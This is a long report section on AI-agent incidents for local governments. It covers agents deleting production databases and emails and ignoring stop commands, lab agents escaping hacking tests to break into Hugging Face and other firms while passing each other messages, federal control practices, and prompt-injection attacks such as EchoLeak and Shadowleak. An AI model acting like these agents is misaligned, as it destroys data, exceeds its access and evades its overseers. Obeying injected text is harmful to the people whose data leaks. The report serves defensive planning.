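The PocketOS incident lasted nine seconds, which was too short for anyone to respond. Dallas took nearly nine hours to start disconnecting servers, but even skilled overnight staff with the authority to disconnect any system could not have saved PocketOS's database. Only a limit already in place when the agent sent the request, or a copy of the data that the request could not reach, could have helped.

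The authority to stop an agent still matters after such a deletion, because the agent may keep acting. Railway observes in its published response, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), that an agent that makes a mistake tends to keep going and can make things worse while trying to repair it. The total damage therefore depends as much on the agent's speed as on how long people take to stop it.

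Crane did notice quickly. He says he had contacted Railway's chief executive on the social network X within ten minutes.

### How much data was lost

On Saturday, a busy day for car rental, customers arrived to collect vehicles and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. He restored the service from a three-month-old backup, so every reservation and account created since then was missing from the PocketOS database. The payment company Stripe was still billing the newer clients whose accounts were missing.

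When Crane published his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. The post, which described three months of lost reservations, drew more than 6.8 million views.

That description was soon out of date. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane and Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, both said Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of the two men making contact. Leib dates Crane's announcement to Sunday 26 April, while Euronews (2026) reports that he confirmed the recovery on Monday. The discrepancy may only reflect time zones. Railway says the customer has "all their data", and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

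So PocketOS probably lost little or no data permanently. Neither company has published a check of the restored records, though, and someone presumably had to merge them with whatever the rental businesses had entered over the weekend. The often-repeated figure of a 30-hour outage is misleading because it measures the time between the deletion and Crane's post. Clients were already working with the old copy by then, and the complete data came back two to three days after the deletion.

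The recovery took half an hour, so most of that time went on reaching somebody who could do it. Crane's statements about Cooper's response are not quite consistent. In his post, Crane quotes a reply from Cooper and then complains that Cooper had not responded publicly, but he later said that Cooper had stepped in the moment he found out. Either way, PocketOS was relying on social media posts to get an urgent request to the right person. Nevada had avoided that search by contracting with recovery specialists in advance.

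### Who was at fault

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. Cursor's documentation advertises "Destructive Guardrails" that can block commands which might damage live systems, and Cursor publicly recommends human approval for privileged operations. Crane lists earlier failures, including one from December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A Cursor team member publicly admitted a critical bug in the mode that was supposed to prevent this. Cursor and Anthropic do not seem to have responded publicly, as Tom's Hardware found no statement from either after the recovery, although journalists had asked both for comment.

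The problem extends beyond one model or tool. In July 2026, several developers reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted files and entire databases without permission, according to OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). That report is an entry in a monitor that collects cases automatically from the news.

Railway accepted part of the blame for the token. Crane had complained that every Railway token was in effect a master key. Abdelwahab replied that the company also offers tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but conceded that its website had not made it obvious which to choose. This only partly answers Crane's complaint, because the narrower tokens limit where a program can act, not what it can do there. A token for managing web domains does not need to be able to delete storage anywhere.

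Railway's defence of the missing confirmation is reasonable. Automated scripts have long relied on its API to carry out their requests once they have logged in, and the company could not distinguish the agent's request from a script's. A simple "are you sure?" prompt would not have helped much, since an agent can answer "yes" as easily as a person can. Crane wants a confirmation that the agent cannot complete, such as a text message to a human.

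Railway instead chose a delay. Its website already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours before destroying them, but deletions through the older route that the agent used took effect at once. Both routes now have the 48-hour delay. This is probably the better remedy, because the scripts keep working and nobody has to be awake to approve a deletion. But somebody has to notice within 48 hours, and a volume deleted on the Friday evening of a holiday weekend would be gone before the office reopened. The delay can also confuse users. In the Railway support thread *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, the user meirelon saw the volumes still listed, concluded that the deletions had failed and kept repeating them.

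The two companies describe the backups differently. Crane says Railway keeps them in the same volume as the data, and quotes its documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Railway says the deletion spread to the backups and made them look unavailable, and that it holds other "disaster backups" at another site. Either way, PocketOS could not access any recent copy by itself, and as in Nevada, the backups were not separate from the live system.

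Cooper blamed "rogue customer AI", which places the cause on the customer's side. Alvim (2026) goes further in *Bad Vibes*, a furious blog post, and accuses Crane of shifting responsibility for his own decisions onto software. The accusation is partly fair, because PocketOS left a powerful token where the agent could read it, allowed the agent to run commands, and had no recent backup outside Railway. But Crane could not easily have discovered how powerful the token was, and Railway changed its product within days, which suggests that it did not consider the customer solely responsible.

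Although a local government in Crane's position could not have fixed Cursor or Railway's API, it could have prevented most of the harm by either keeping the token where the agent could not access it or storing a recent backup outside Railway.

### Instructions and permissions

PocketOS had given its agent written safety rules, and Cursor supplies its own. Crane says these rules failed because they are "advisory, not enforcing".

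A model receives its instructions as text, along with the task, the files the agent has opened and the results of its earlier commands. It chooses its next action based on all of this. A rule against deleting things makes deletion less likely, but unless someone has built a separate check, the computer carries out the model's actions without comparing them with the rule.

An enforced permission is applied outside the agent, by the system that receives its requests. That system looks up what the agent's account is allowed to do and refuses anything else, even if the agent has misunderstood its task, forgotten its instructions or followed an attacker's. For example, instead of just telling a permits agent never to delete an application, a city could give it an account that can add and update applications but not delete them. Any attempt to delete one would then fail. The agent could still blank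 out an application by updating it, so the city would also need to keep earlier versions.

A rule works only if the agent recognises that it applies. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it quoted an instruction never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a program that tracks changes to code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. The rule's wording therefore did not cover the deletion, although its purpose clearly did, and the agent wrote afterwards that deleting a volume was far worse than a destructive git command. The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. If that is true, even a perfectly worded rule about live data might have failed, because the agent did not think it was touching live data.

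The agent's account of its reasons is weak evidence, however. Crane treats it as a confession, but Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* points out that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the conversation, and that agents can be sycophantic. An angry customer who asks why the agent broke the rules is likely to get an apology that lists broken rules. The command the agent sent to Railway is much better evidence. In a similar case in July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a database. According to Fortune (2025), the user said he should have challenged what the agent told him about the deletion, which turned out to be wrong. Staff investigating an agent should therefore start from the action log and treat the agent's explanation as a lead to check.

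An agent can also get around its permissions by using credentials that nobody gave it. PocketOS's agent found the token in a file and could then do whatever the token allowed. A city's list of the access it has deliberately granted to an agent will understate what the agent can do if the folders it can read contain passwords, like the folder of passwords that intruders found in Suffolk County. *I Violated Every Principle* (2026), from the cybersecurity research firm IANS, recommends treating agents as privileged accounts, the category normally reserved for administrators. This makes sense even for an agent that fixes bugs in a test environment, which is what PocketOS's agent was doing.

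### An agent that ignored its stop command

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, whose job is to make AI systems do what people intend, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She had told it to "confirm before acting", according to PC Gamer. It began quickly deleting her messages and kept going despite repeated commands to stop, which she sent from her phone. "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a ..." she wrote, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*. The agent deleted more than 200 emails, according to Dataconomy.

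Yue had first tested the agent on a small "toy" inbox, where it did well enough to earn her trust. She thinks the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which an agent replaces the earlier part of its history with a summary because the full text is too long for its model to handle. Her instruction to ask first seems to have been left out of that summary. If so, a test on a small inbox could not have revealed the fault, because it would not have triggered compaction. A council runs the same risk if it tests an agent on fifty applications and then connects it to fifty thousand.

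Her stop command failed for a related reason. It was another message to the agent, so it could work only if the agent read it and complied. Yue had the authority to stop the agent and knew within moments that she needed to, but she couldn't force it to stop until she got to the computer it ran on. A vendor-hosted agent may run on a machine that city staff can't get to, in which case the city itself needs to be able to disable the agent's account.

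### DataTalks.Club

Two months before the PocketOS deletion, an agent destroyed the website for DataTalks.Club's online courses, this time while the owner was watching. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the courses, describes his own mistakes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published in his newsletter, alexeyondata. He was using Anthropic's Claude Code to set up a second website with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud servers based on a file that lists what exists. The agent advised him to keep the two sites separate, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

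Grigorev had just changed computers and left the file on the old one, so Terraform behaved as though nothing existed and started to build everything again. He stopped it, told the agent to remove the duplicates, and fetched the old file. Without his noticing, the agent unpacked that file and replaced the current one with it. It then said it would use Terraform's destroy command, since this would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting the duplicates one by one. That seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it go ahead. But the file now in use described the real course platform, and at about 11 p.m. on 26 February Terraform deleted the platform, along with two and a half years of students' work and all the automatic backups.

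Many organisations plan to control agents by having a person approve any risky action. Grigorev had the chance to stop the command and a plausible explanation to judge it by, but he let it through because he was thinking of a list that the agent had since replaced. An approval step needs to show the person exactly what will be deleted. Grigorev would have responded very differently to "delete the course database" than to "delete 14 duplicate items".

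Grigorev's host, Amazon Web Services, found a backup that he could not see in his own account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. His usual contact had not answered at midnight, so he paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his bill, and got a reply in around 40 minutes. After the restoration, he counted 1,943,200 rows in one table, which is more evidence of a full recovery than PocketOS or Railway has offered.

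His agents no longer execute commands. They can propose changes, and he reads the plan and runs it himself. He also set up backups outside Terraform's control and an automatic test of them. Every night, the test restores the latest backup, runs a simple query on it and shuts the copy down, so he pays only for storage. Few councils test their backups nearly that often, but a small technical team could build something similar.

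Grigorev and Crane were lucky that their hosts held copies that neither the customer nor the agent could see. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, recovered a year of lecture notes through the file-storage service Dropbox after Claude deleted them while renumbering pages, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (2026). The makers of a television series reportedly lost a finished season to an agent with access to their production server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (2026). A council that keeps its database on a server in its own basement has no hosting company with a spare copy, only the backups it made itself. It would also find a child protection file much harder to rebuild than a rental booking,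 which it can reconstruct from a payment receipt.

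## The 2026 test escapes: AI agents that entered other organisations' systems

PocketOS and DataTalks.Club were using the agents that deleted their data, so both quickly knew what had caused the damage. An agent can also harm an organisation that is not using it. In summer 2026, several AI laboratories disclosed that agents under test had broken into the systems of organisations that had no part in the tests. Most of the victims they described were companies, but local governments run similar websites and databases, and in June an OpenAI agent entered a government-owned statistics portal in Australia.

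The tests measured how well AI models can hack. Laboratories want to know this before they release a model, and they often switch off its usual safeguards to see everything it can do. Many of the tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text, the "flag". Agents were able to reach other organisations' systems because the testers relied on isolation that had gaps, or allowed internet access without clear limits on its use.

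### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The most serious case involved ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks in which each agent had to attack a piece of software and retrieve a flag. The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents that got stuck rarely gave up, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Instead they got onto the internet, found a way to leave one another messages, and searched other organisations' systems for the answers. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of this activity.

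On 9 July an agent took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running for a related test, but found no answers there. On 10 July agents found working logins for Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Users had left the logins exposed on the internet. By the next day the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. They then reached dozens of servers, some private data and the credentials to the company's messaging platform.

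The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. Most of them already had the right flag, but they had read that ExploitGym also checks how a solver found it, which OpenAI's version of the test did not do. Some agents refused to take part, and one called the hacking "clearly unethical" in its written reasoning. Another raised a similar objection but went ahead when a fellow agent posted a message telling it to.

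Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. It announced the attack on 16 July without identifying OpenAI as the source, and said the intruder had accessed some internal datasets and credentials, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Co-founder Clement Delangue later wrote that the company had suspected a "frontier lab" (one of the companies building the most advanced models) because the agent was so sophisticated. His post appears in Aaj News' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*.

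OpenAI's monitoring flagged odd activity on its internal systems on 19 July. The next day, OpenAI connected this activity to Hugging Face. It then told Hugging Face and publicly disclosed its role on 21 July. Hugging Face therefore had no confirmation of who had attacked it until four or five days after its own announcement.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. The security team opened an incident the next day, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, but the people leading the response did not know the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May. OpenAI restarted the tests, and the agents were back on the internet on 8 July. Suffolk County also had warnings that never reached the right people, and Colorado's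 transportation department also restarted before it had closed every way in. A city's IT department should plan for making both mistakes, since one of the world's best-funded technology companies made them within six weeks.

OpenAI already had software that reads models' written reasoning and flags dangerous plans, but it was not running on these tests. The company says its current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is probably true, but OpenAI improved the software using what it had learned from this incident, so this is weaker evidence of how well it would catch a different one.

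The first public account was also incomplete. By the end of July OpenAI had found its agents had affected more outside organisations than it first reported, according to *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT. On 26 August OpenAI published a full technical report, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent one. Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* that the company had still not disclosed everything.

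One of OpenAI's changes is that staff who receive an alert of the most severe kind should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Dallas's security team identified a possible attack at 2:54 a.m., so a similar rule would have given it until 3:24 to rule out an attack. However, disconnecting a police dispatch system is much more disruptive than pausing a laboratory test.

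### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 past test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. It began the review on Thursday 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests that day. By Friday it had found three cases, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three involved test environments run by Irregular, an outside company that evaluates models for AI laboratories. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and neither company realised that internet access was on.

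In the first case, the fictional company that Claude had to attack shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the second, Claude published malicious software on a public site where programmers share code. The software stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. In the third, Claude scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application.

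Anthropic tried to contact the three organisations on 27 July and had reached two by 30 July. Neither had noticed anything. The earliest intrusions dated from April, about three months before Anthropic's first attempt to contact the victims. The sample is tiny, but it fits the worry that an intruder who isn't seeking a ransom can go unnoticed for a long time. The agents used basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords, like the one that let attackers into Hackney.

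Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the model was mostly following instructions in a situation the testers had misdescribed. That is fair for the third case, in which the model stopped once it worked out that its target was real. It is less convincing for the first, in which an older model recognised in all four runs that the company was real and carried on. The distinction matters for fixing the model, but the company with the exposed database must do the same cleanup either way.

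### Tests run by outside evaluators

On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed incidents in two tests of its models run by other organisations. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, ran one of the tests. Starting on 25 July, it set agents to attack three connected practice networks and find a flag. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could fetch tools as a human attacker would, but had not told them what else they could do with it.

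AISI counted 19 events in which agents went beyond the test. Two involved OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved models from another laboratory. The OpenAI model used an access token that the other laboratory's agent had left in public view, opened accounts with outside companies and connected a machine to the public internet. OpenAI's account gives no sign that its model damaged anyone's systems. AISI's monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August.

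The other test was Irregular's. As in Anthropic's first case, the name of a made-up target matched a real website, and OpenAI's model broke into the real site and operated it with credentials it had found. The two accounts are so alike that they may describe the same exercise and even the same victim, but neither laboratory names the site. Irregular told OpenAI about the break-in on 29 July, two days after Anthropic alerted Irregular to Anthropic's cases.

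| Test | Outside party | First to notice | Time to notice | When the outside party heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ExploitGym | Hugging Face | Hugging Face | 6 days at most | 20 or 21 July |
| OpenAI, ExploitGym | A Modal customer | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Anthropic, with Irregular | Three unnamed organisations | Anthropic | About three months for the earliest | 27 July for two, third not reached by 30 July |
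| AISI | Providers of online services | AISI | 3 days from the start of the test | Not published |
| Irregular, with OpenAI models | Owner of a real website | Apparently Irregular | Not published | Date not published |

Google and Meta also said that their models had escaped from tests and hacked real organisations (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). Many of the laboratories' researchers think there may have been hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes over the summer. Nobody has a reliable count, since most laboratories would have to search their records, as Anthropic did, to get one.

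### A city on the receiving end

If another organisation's agent broke into a city's systems, the city's staff would see the same signs as in any other intrusion, such as an unexplained login. They should follow the ordinary response plan, and they would have little reason to suspect that a laboratory's test was the cause. Even Hugging Face's staff, who work with AI every day, could only guess what kind of company was responsible.

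The city would have no contract with the operator. Crane could press Railway as a customer, and Grigorev could pay Amazon for faster support, but the city would have no support line to call and no promised response time. Alan Shark, a public administration scholar, argues in Route Fifty's *The great AI escape(s)* that governments should require AI vendors to disclose safety incidents by a set deadline. His proposed clause would help with agents the city has bought, but it covers only the specific product a government has deployed. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was unreleased, so his clause would not have covered it. A broader clause could cover any incident that involves the city's systems, but it would still bind only companies the city does business with.

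The operator also holds the agent's logs, which could leave a city better off than after a ransomware attack. Criminals don't provide an accurate list of what they took, and Columbus spent months going through stolen files to work out whose details were in them. A laboratory can read what its agent did step by step, as Anthropic did when it counted the systems that had run Claude's malicious software. The city would still depend on the laboratory to share what it found and to get it right, and its first account may be wrong, as OpenAI's was. Anthropic promised to publish a lightly redacted transcript of one case and said it could not yet release the others, to protect the organisations affected.

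The logs also create a privacy problem. If an agent read residents' records, its log may contain copies of them. The city would want the laboratory to keep the log as evidence, limit who can open it and delete the personal data once the investigation ends, but a laboratory has no obvious reason to offer all this without being asked.

The city also could not switch the agent off, because its authority ends at the edge of its own network. It can close the accounts and servers it controls, but the agent may have another way in. Hugging Face contained the intrusion on its side, but OpenAI's agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems until the company began stopping the tests on 19 July. Agents that share discoveries are also harder to shut out, because one that loses its access can use a login that another has found.

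A message from a stranger saying that their AI has been inside the council's network looks a lot like a scam. Anthropic has not explained why it could not reach the third organisation, but a small town whose only public address is a general inbox could be just as hard to reach. Once the message gets through, a legal deadline may start. A British council normally has 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. When that period starts, the council may know only what the laboratory has told it.

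### The ten federal practices

On 16 October 2026, after these disclosures, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices, grouped into five stages, for handling control incidents, in which an agent overrides its operator's controls on its own. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test agents.

The first stage, prepare, has two practices and contains the most concrete advice. Practice 1 covers technical controls. Operators should give an agent only the access its task requires, state the task's limits in its instructions, restrict its network connections to an approved list where possible, and let agents communicate only through intended channels. They should also build a quick way to cut an agent off and write a policy that automated systems can enforce. The agencies tell operators to assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and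 vulnerabilities". Several of these points closely match the summer's failures. OpenAI's agents communicated through unintended channels, and Anthropic's instructions set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

Under Practice 2, which concerns people, operators should define incidents, near-misses and their severity levels in advance, run drills, give outsiders a way to report incidents, and work with independent auditors. Johnson reports that critics fault OpenAI and Anthropic for relying too heavily on a few small research groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, and not enough on established security firms. OpenAI did bring in CrowdStrike after its incident.

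Practices 3 and 4 call on operators to detect problems by monitoring for unexpected activity, and to test the monitors and protect them from interference. The agencies caution against relying only on other AI systems to watch an agent. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that laboratories had come to rely almost entirely on AI for this monitoring, because the tests generate more data than people can read. A city with one or two agents produces far less data, so a person could plausibly review a useful share of it.

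When an incident occurs, practice 5 is to collect, keep and analyse evidence, and practice 6 is to limit and shut down the unwanted activity. Practice 5 may matter most to an outside organisation, because the operator's logs could be the only full record of what the agent did in that organisation's systems. The record would be lost if the laboratory deleted those logs on a routine schedule.

The only recovery practice, number 7, is to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume. Before OpenAI's restart in July, for example, staff had fixed the faults they knew about, but the agents soon found others. According to Johnson, the agencies also want senior executives to take part personally in decisions to pause or restart agents, after hearing the risks. In a city, this would fall to someone like the city manager, who can weigh a slower permits service against the chance of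 a second incident.

Under the last three practices, operators should coordinate with affected parties (8), notify the government (9) and share information publicly (10). OpenAI and Anthropic had done at least part of this in July, before the practices existed. Within about three days of identifying victims, both companies told those they could reach, and they published accounts that month. It is hard to know whether a less prominent company would do the same without reporters asking questions.

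### Do the practices leave victims without guidance?

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the agencies' advice leaves victims "dangerously exposed". Parnes co-founded Mitiga, which sells incident response, so he has a commercial interest in victims feeling exposed. His complaint is still worth checking against the two parts of the advice that mention outsiders.

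Practice 2.3 asks operators to create channels for receiving reports of control incidents and information from affected third parties. A victim can use these channels only if it knows or suspects whose agent was involved. Hugging Face could have sent its evidence to every large laboratory and asked each to check its logs, but a county that had found one strange login would not know to do this. Practice 8 asks operators to coordinate with affected parties. This helps even a victim that has noticed nothing, like the two organisations Anthropic reached, but only if the operator discovers the problem and chooses to follow voluntary advice.

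Parnes is right that the practices assign duties to operators and don't give victims a plan. But "dangerously exposed" goes too far, because most of what a victim must do in the first hours is the same as for any intrusion, and there is plenty of guidance on that. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026), published the same day as Parnes's article, reports new defensive guidance from CISA as government agencies and critical infrastructure face more AI-driven attacks. Faster containment helps a city whether the agent belongs to a criminal or a laboratory.

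Victims mostly lack help with what to do after they learn who the operator is. In a readiness checklist, SANS, a security training organisation, asks whether an organisation's response plan covers a vendor's internal test breaching its systems, including "who to call, what to request, and what you owe customers". Few local governments could say yes. NIST has more work planned, but its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, refers to clarifying responsibilities among developers, deployers and users, which does not include a town that a stranger's agent breaks into.

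### Regulators

The US federal response to the escapes has so far included hearings and voluntary advice. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called the Hugging Face incident alarming and complained that there was no real regulation of AI, according to Aaj News.

By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The legal outcome is uncertain because some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act exempts research, and this exemption could cover tests of unreleased models. If it does, an organisation harmed by a laboratory's test would have to rely on other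 laws, such as those on data protection or computer misuse, or sue the laboratory.

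## Hijacked agents: instructions hidden in documents and messages

An outsider can take control of a city's own AI agent without a password, just by putting the right instructions in a document or message that the agent reads. This differs from the escapes from tests in summer 2026, when nobody outside the laboratories was steering the agents. City agents are unusually exposed to hijacking because much of their work is reading what strangers send in.

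### How a permit form can redirect an agent

Suppose a city uses an agent to process building permit applications. The agent reads each uploaded form, checks that it is complete, updates the case record and emails the applicant. One resident uploads a form that contains hidden instructions for the agent, perhaps in white text on a white page. An official who opens the form sees nothing odd, but an agent that works from the file's text reads the instructions too.

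Like PocketOS's agent, the permits agent receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one sequence of text. Nothing in that text reliably distinguishes the city's instructions from sentences in a document. If a passage in a document reads like an instruction, the model may treat it as one, and the agent may approve the application or email the applicant somebody else's file.

A human clerk who found instructions hidden in an application would know that the applicant wrote them. Ordinary software also has less trouble than an AI agent, because a web form that asks for a date can reject anything else. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that everyday language is too flexible for this kind of check. A city could accept only forms with fixed fields, but the agent is meant to read documents that don't fit them.

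Developers can make a hijack less likely by labeling outside text as untrusted and training models to ignore commands inside it. But the label is also text, so, like PocketOS's written safety rules, it works only if the model follows it.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) gives three conditions for such an attack to steal data: the system must have access to private data, read text that an attacker can influence, and be able to send information out. The permits agent meets all three. The city can't stop it from reading residents' forms, but it could let the agent open only the current applicant's file, or have staff send the emails that the agent drafts. These conditions cover only data theft. A hijacked agent that can approve applications could do damage without sending any information out.

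### The Copilot flaw

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into programs such as Outlook, Word and Teams. It answers employees' questions by searching the emails and files they can access. Local governments use the same family of products. St. Paul, for example, was running its email and chat in Microsoft's cloud when criminals attacked the city in 2025.

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs found a way to make Microsoft's Copilot send an organisation's private data to an outsider. They called it EchoLeak and reported it privately to Microsoft. The attacker only needed to send an employee an ordinary-looking email. It had no malicious attachment, so a conventional email filter had little to catch. The employee did not need to open it or click on anything, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*.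 When the employee later asked Copilot about a subject mentioned in the email, such as staff leave, Copilot retrieved the email and followed the instructions in it. Its answer leaked data as soon as the employee's program displayed it, with no sign that an outside email had shaped it.

The attacker could have obtained anything Copilot had gathered for that employee, including emails, internal files and earlier chats. In a council, the damage would have depended on whose account was attacked, since a payroll officer can see bank details and a children's social worker can see case notes. Copilot could not send emails by itself, but that would not have made it safe.

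Microsoft defended the program with a filter for injected instructions, a rule that removed outside links from answers, and a limit on which websites it could contact. The researchers got past all three. Microsoft began fixing the flaw in the spring and completed the fix on its own servers in May. The company and Aim Labs made the flaw public on 11 June.

There is no sign that EchoLeak harmed anyone. Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first "zero-click" attack on an AI agent*. In the public vulnerability record reproduced by GCVE (2025), CISA's assessment from three days after the disclosure lists exploitation as "none". Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from an AI product in general use, but only the researchers who reported it are known to have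 done so. Still, the flaw remained at least partly open for about four months after they found it, and because Microsoft runs the service, customers have to rely largely on its word about that period.

The GCVE record also lists two severity scores for the flaw, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The second score is lower mainly because the database did not count the flaw as letting an attacker cross from one protected system into another. IT departments use these scores to decide what to patch first, but in this case they had nothing to patch.

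### Why intrusion detection may stay silent

The Royal group was hard to detect in Dallas because it used a valid service account, but there was still an intruder on the network to find. A hijacked agent logs in as it does every day, from the usual place, with the access the city gave it. The only malicious object is a paragraph of text, which antivirus software would not normally flag.

The stolen data may not pass through the city's network. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Shadowleak, a related attack that researchers demonstrated on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool while it was connected to a Gmail account. Hidden instructions in an email made the tool find sensitive messages and send their contents to a web address the attacker had chosen. The request came from the provider's servers, so a city might not see such a request in the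 user's browser or in the security software on its own computers.

Logs can also be unreliable. Joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its counterparts in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand describes an invented example of a purchasing agent. The organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through it without setting off any alarm. The audit log looks legitimate because it shows a trusted agent doing the kind of thing it normally does. In another example, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and delete the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its account has permission.

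A city can still detect a hijacked agent by checking what it does. If a permits agent normally emails one applicant per case and then emails 400 people in an hour, a simple limit on outgoing messages would catch it. A rule that no permit can go out without a recorded inspection would catch a false approval, whatever caused it. The permits office is better placed than the security team to write these checks, because they cover the city's business rather than its network. They work best when the agent's job is narrow. They would probably miss an attacker who took only one record with each application.

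### What the vendor's fix leaves to the customer

When the Log4j flaw appeared in December 2021, Suffolk County's staff had to search for copies of the vulnerable software themselves, and they missed some. Microsoft repaired Copilot on its own servers, so every customer received the fix without doing anything. For a town with two IT staff, this is a major advantage of buying an agent from a large vendor.

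But the fix dealt with only one way of getting data out of one product. Aim Security warned that the technique might work on other AI applications, and Willison wrote that similar attacks had already turned up in a dozen products. A smaller company's permit software could have the same weakness, and fewer researchers would be looking for it.

Some protections also make an AI assistant less useful. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside communications in certain situations. A council that turned them on would be safer, but its assistant could no longer summarise residents' emails, which may be the main reason the council wanted it. Microsoft can't decide for the council whether to accept that loss.

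Only the customer can decide what the agent can reach. Copilot can read whatever the employee can read, including a forgotten folder that somebody opened to the whole council years ago. The employee might never look in that folder, but Copilot can search it in response to any question. Cleaning up these permissions is tedious, but it protects against curious staff and stolen passwords as well as hijacked agents.

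The five countries' agencies go much further, advising organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Few of the uses that attract local governments clearly fit that description. Agents already answer non-emergency calls for the San Diego County sheriff, and London boroughs are studying them for adult social care. Local governments under budget pressure probably won't follow advice this strict, but it is a sensible default for any agent that reads strangers' documents and can also change records. The agencies also warn against checking an agent's permissions only at start-up, because an attacker who takes over later can use access that the organisation should have withdrawn.

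The customer also needs a way to shut the agent off. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, interim advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) includes being able to halt an agent quickly, along with human oversight and monitoring. A vendor's fix stops further theft, but a council still has to ask the vendor whether its data was taken before the fix, and the answer will depend on which records the vendor kept.

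### How often defences fail

Researchers still break these systems regularly. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. One target was Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. Another attack poisoned an agent's memory, the notes it keeps and reads again later. Memory attacks are especially hard for a city to clean up because deleting the malicious document would not remove the notes the agent had already taken from it.

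These four successful attacks show that the defences can fail, but not how often, because nobody announces failed attacks. The Shadowleak researchers report that their attack succeeded every time in repeated controlled tests, but they were testing one polished attack on one product. There is no published figure for how often the permits tool a city is about to buy would resist a determined applicant, and a vendor's own figure would probably cover attacks the vendor already knew about.

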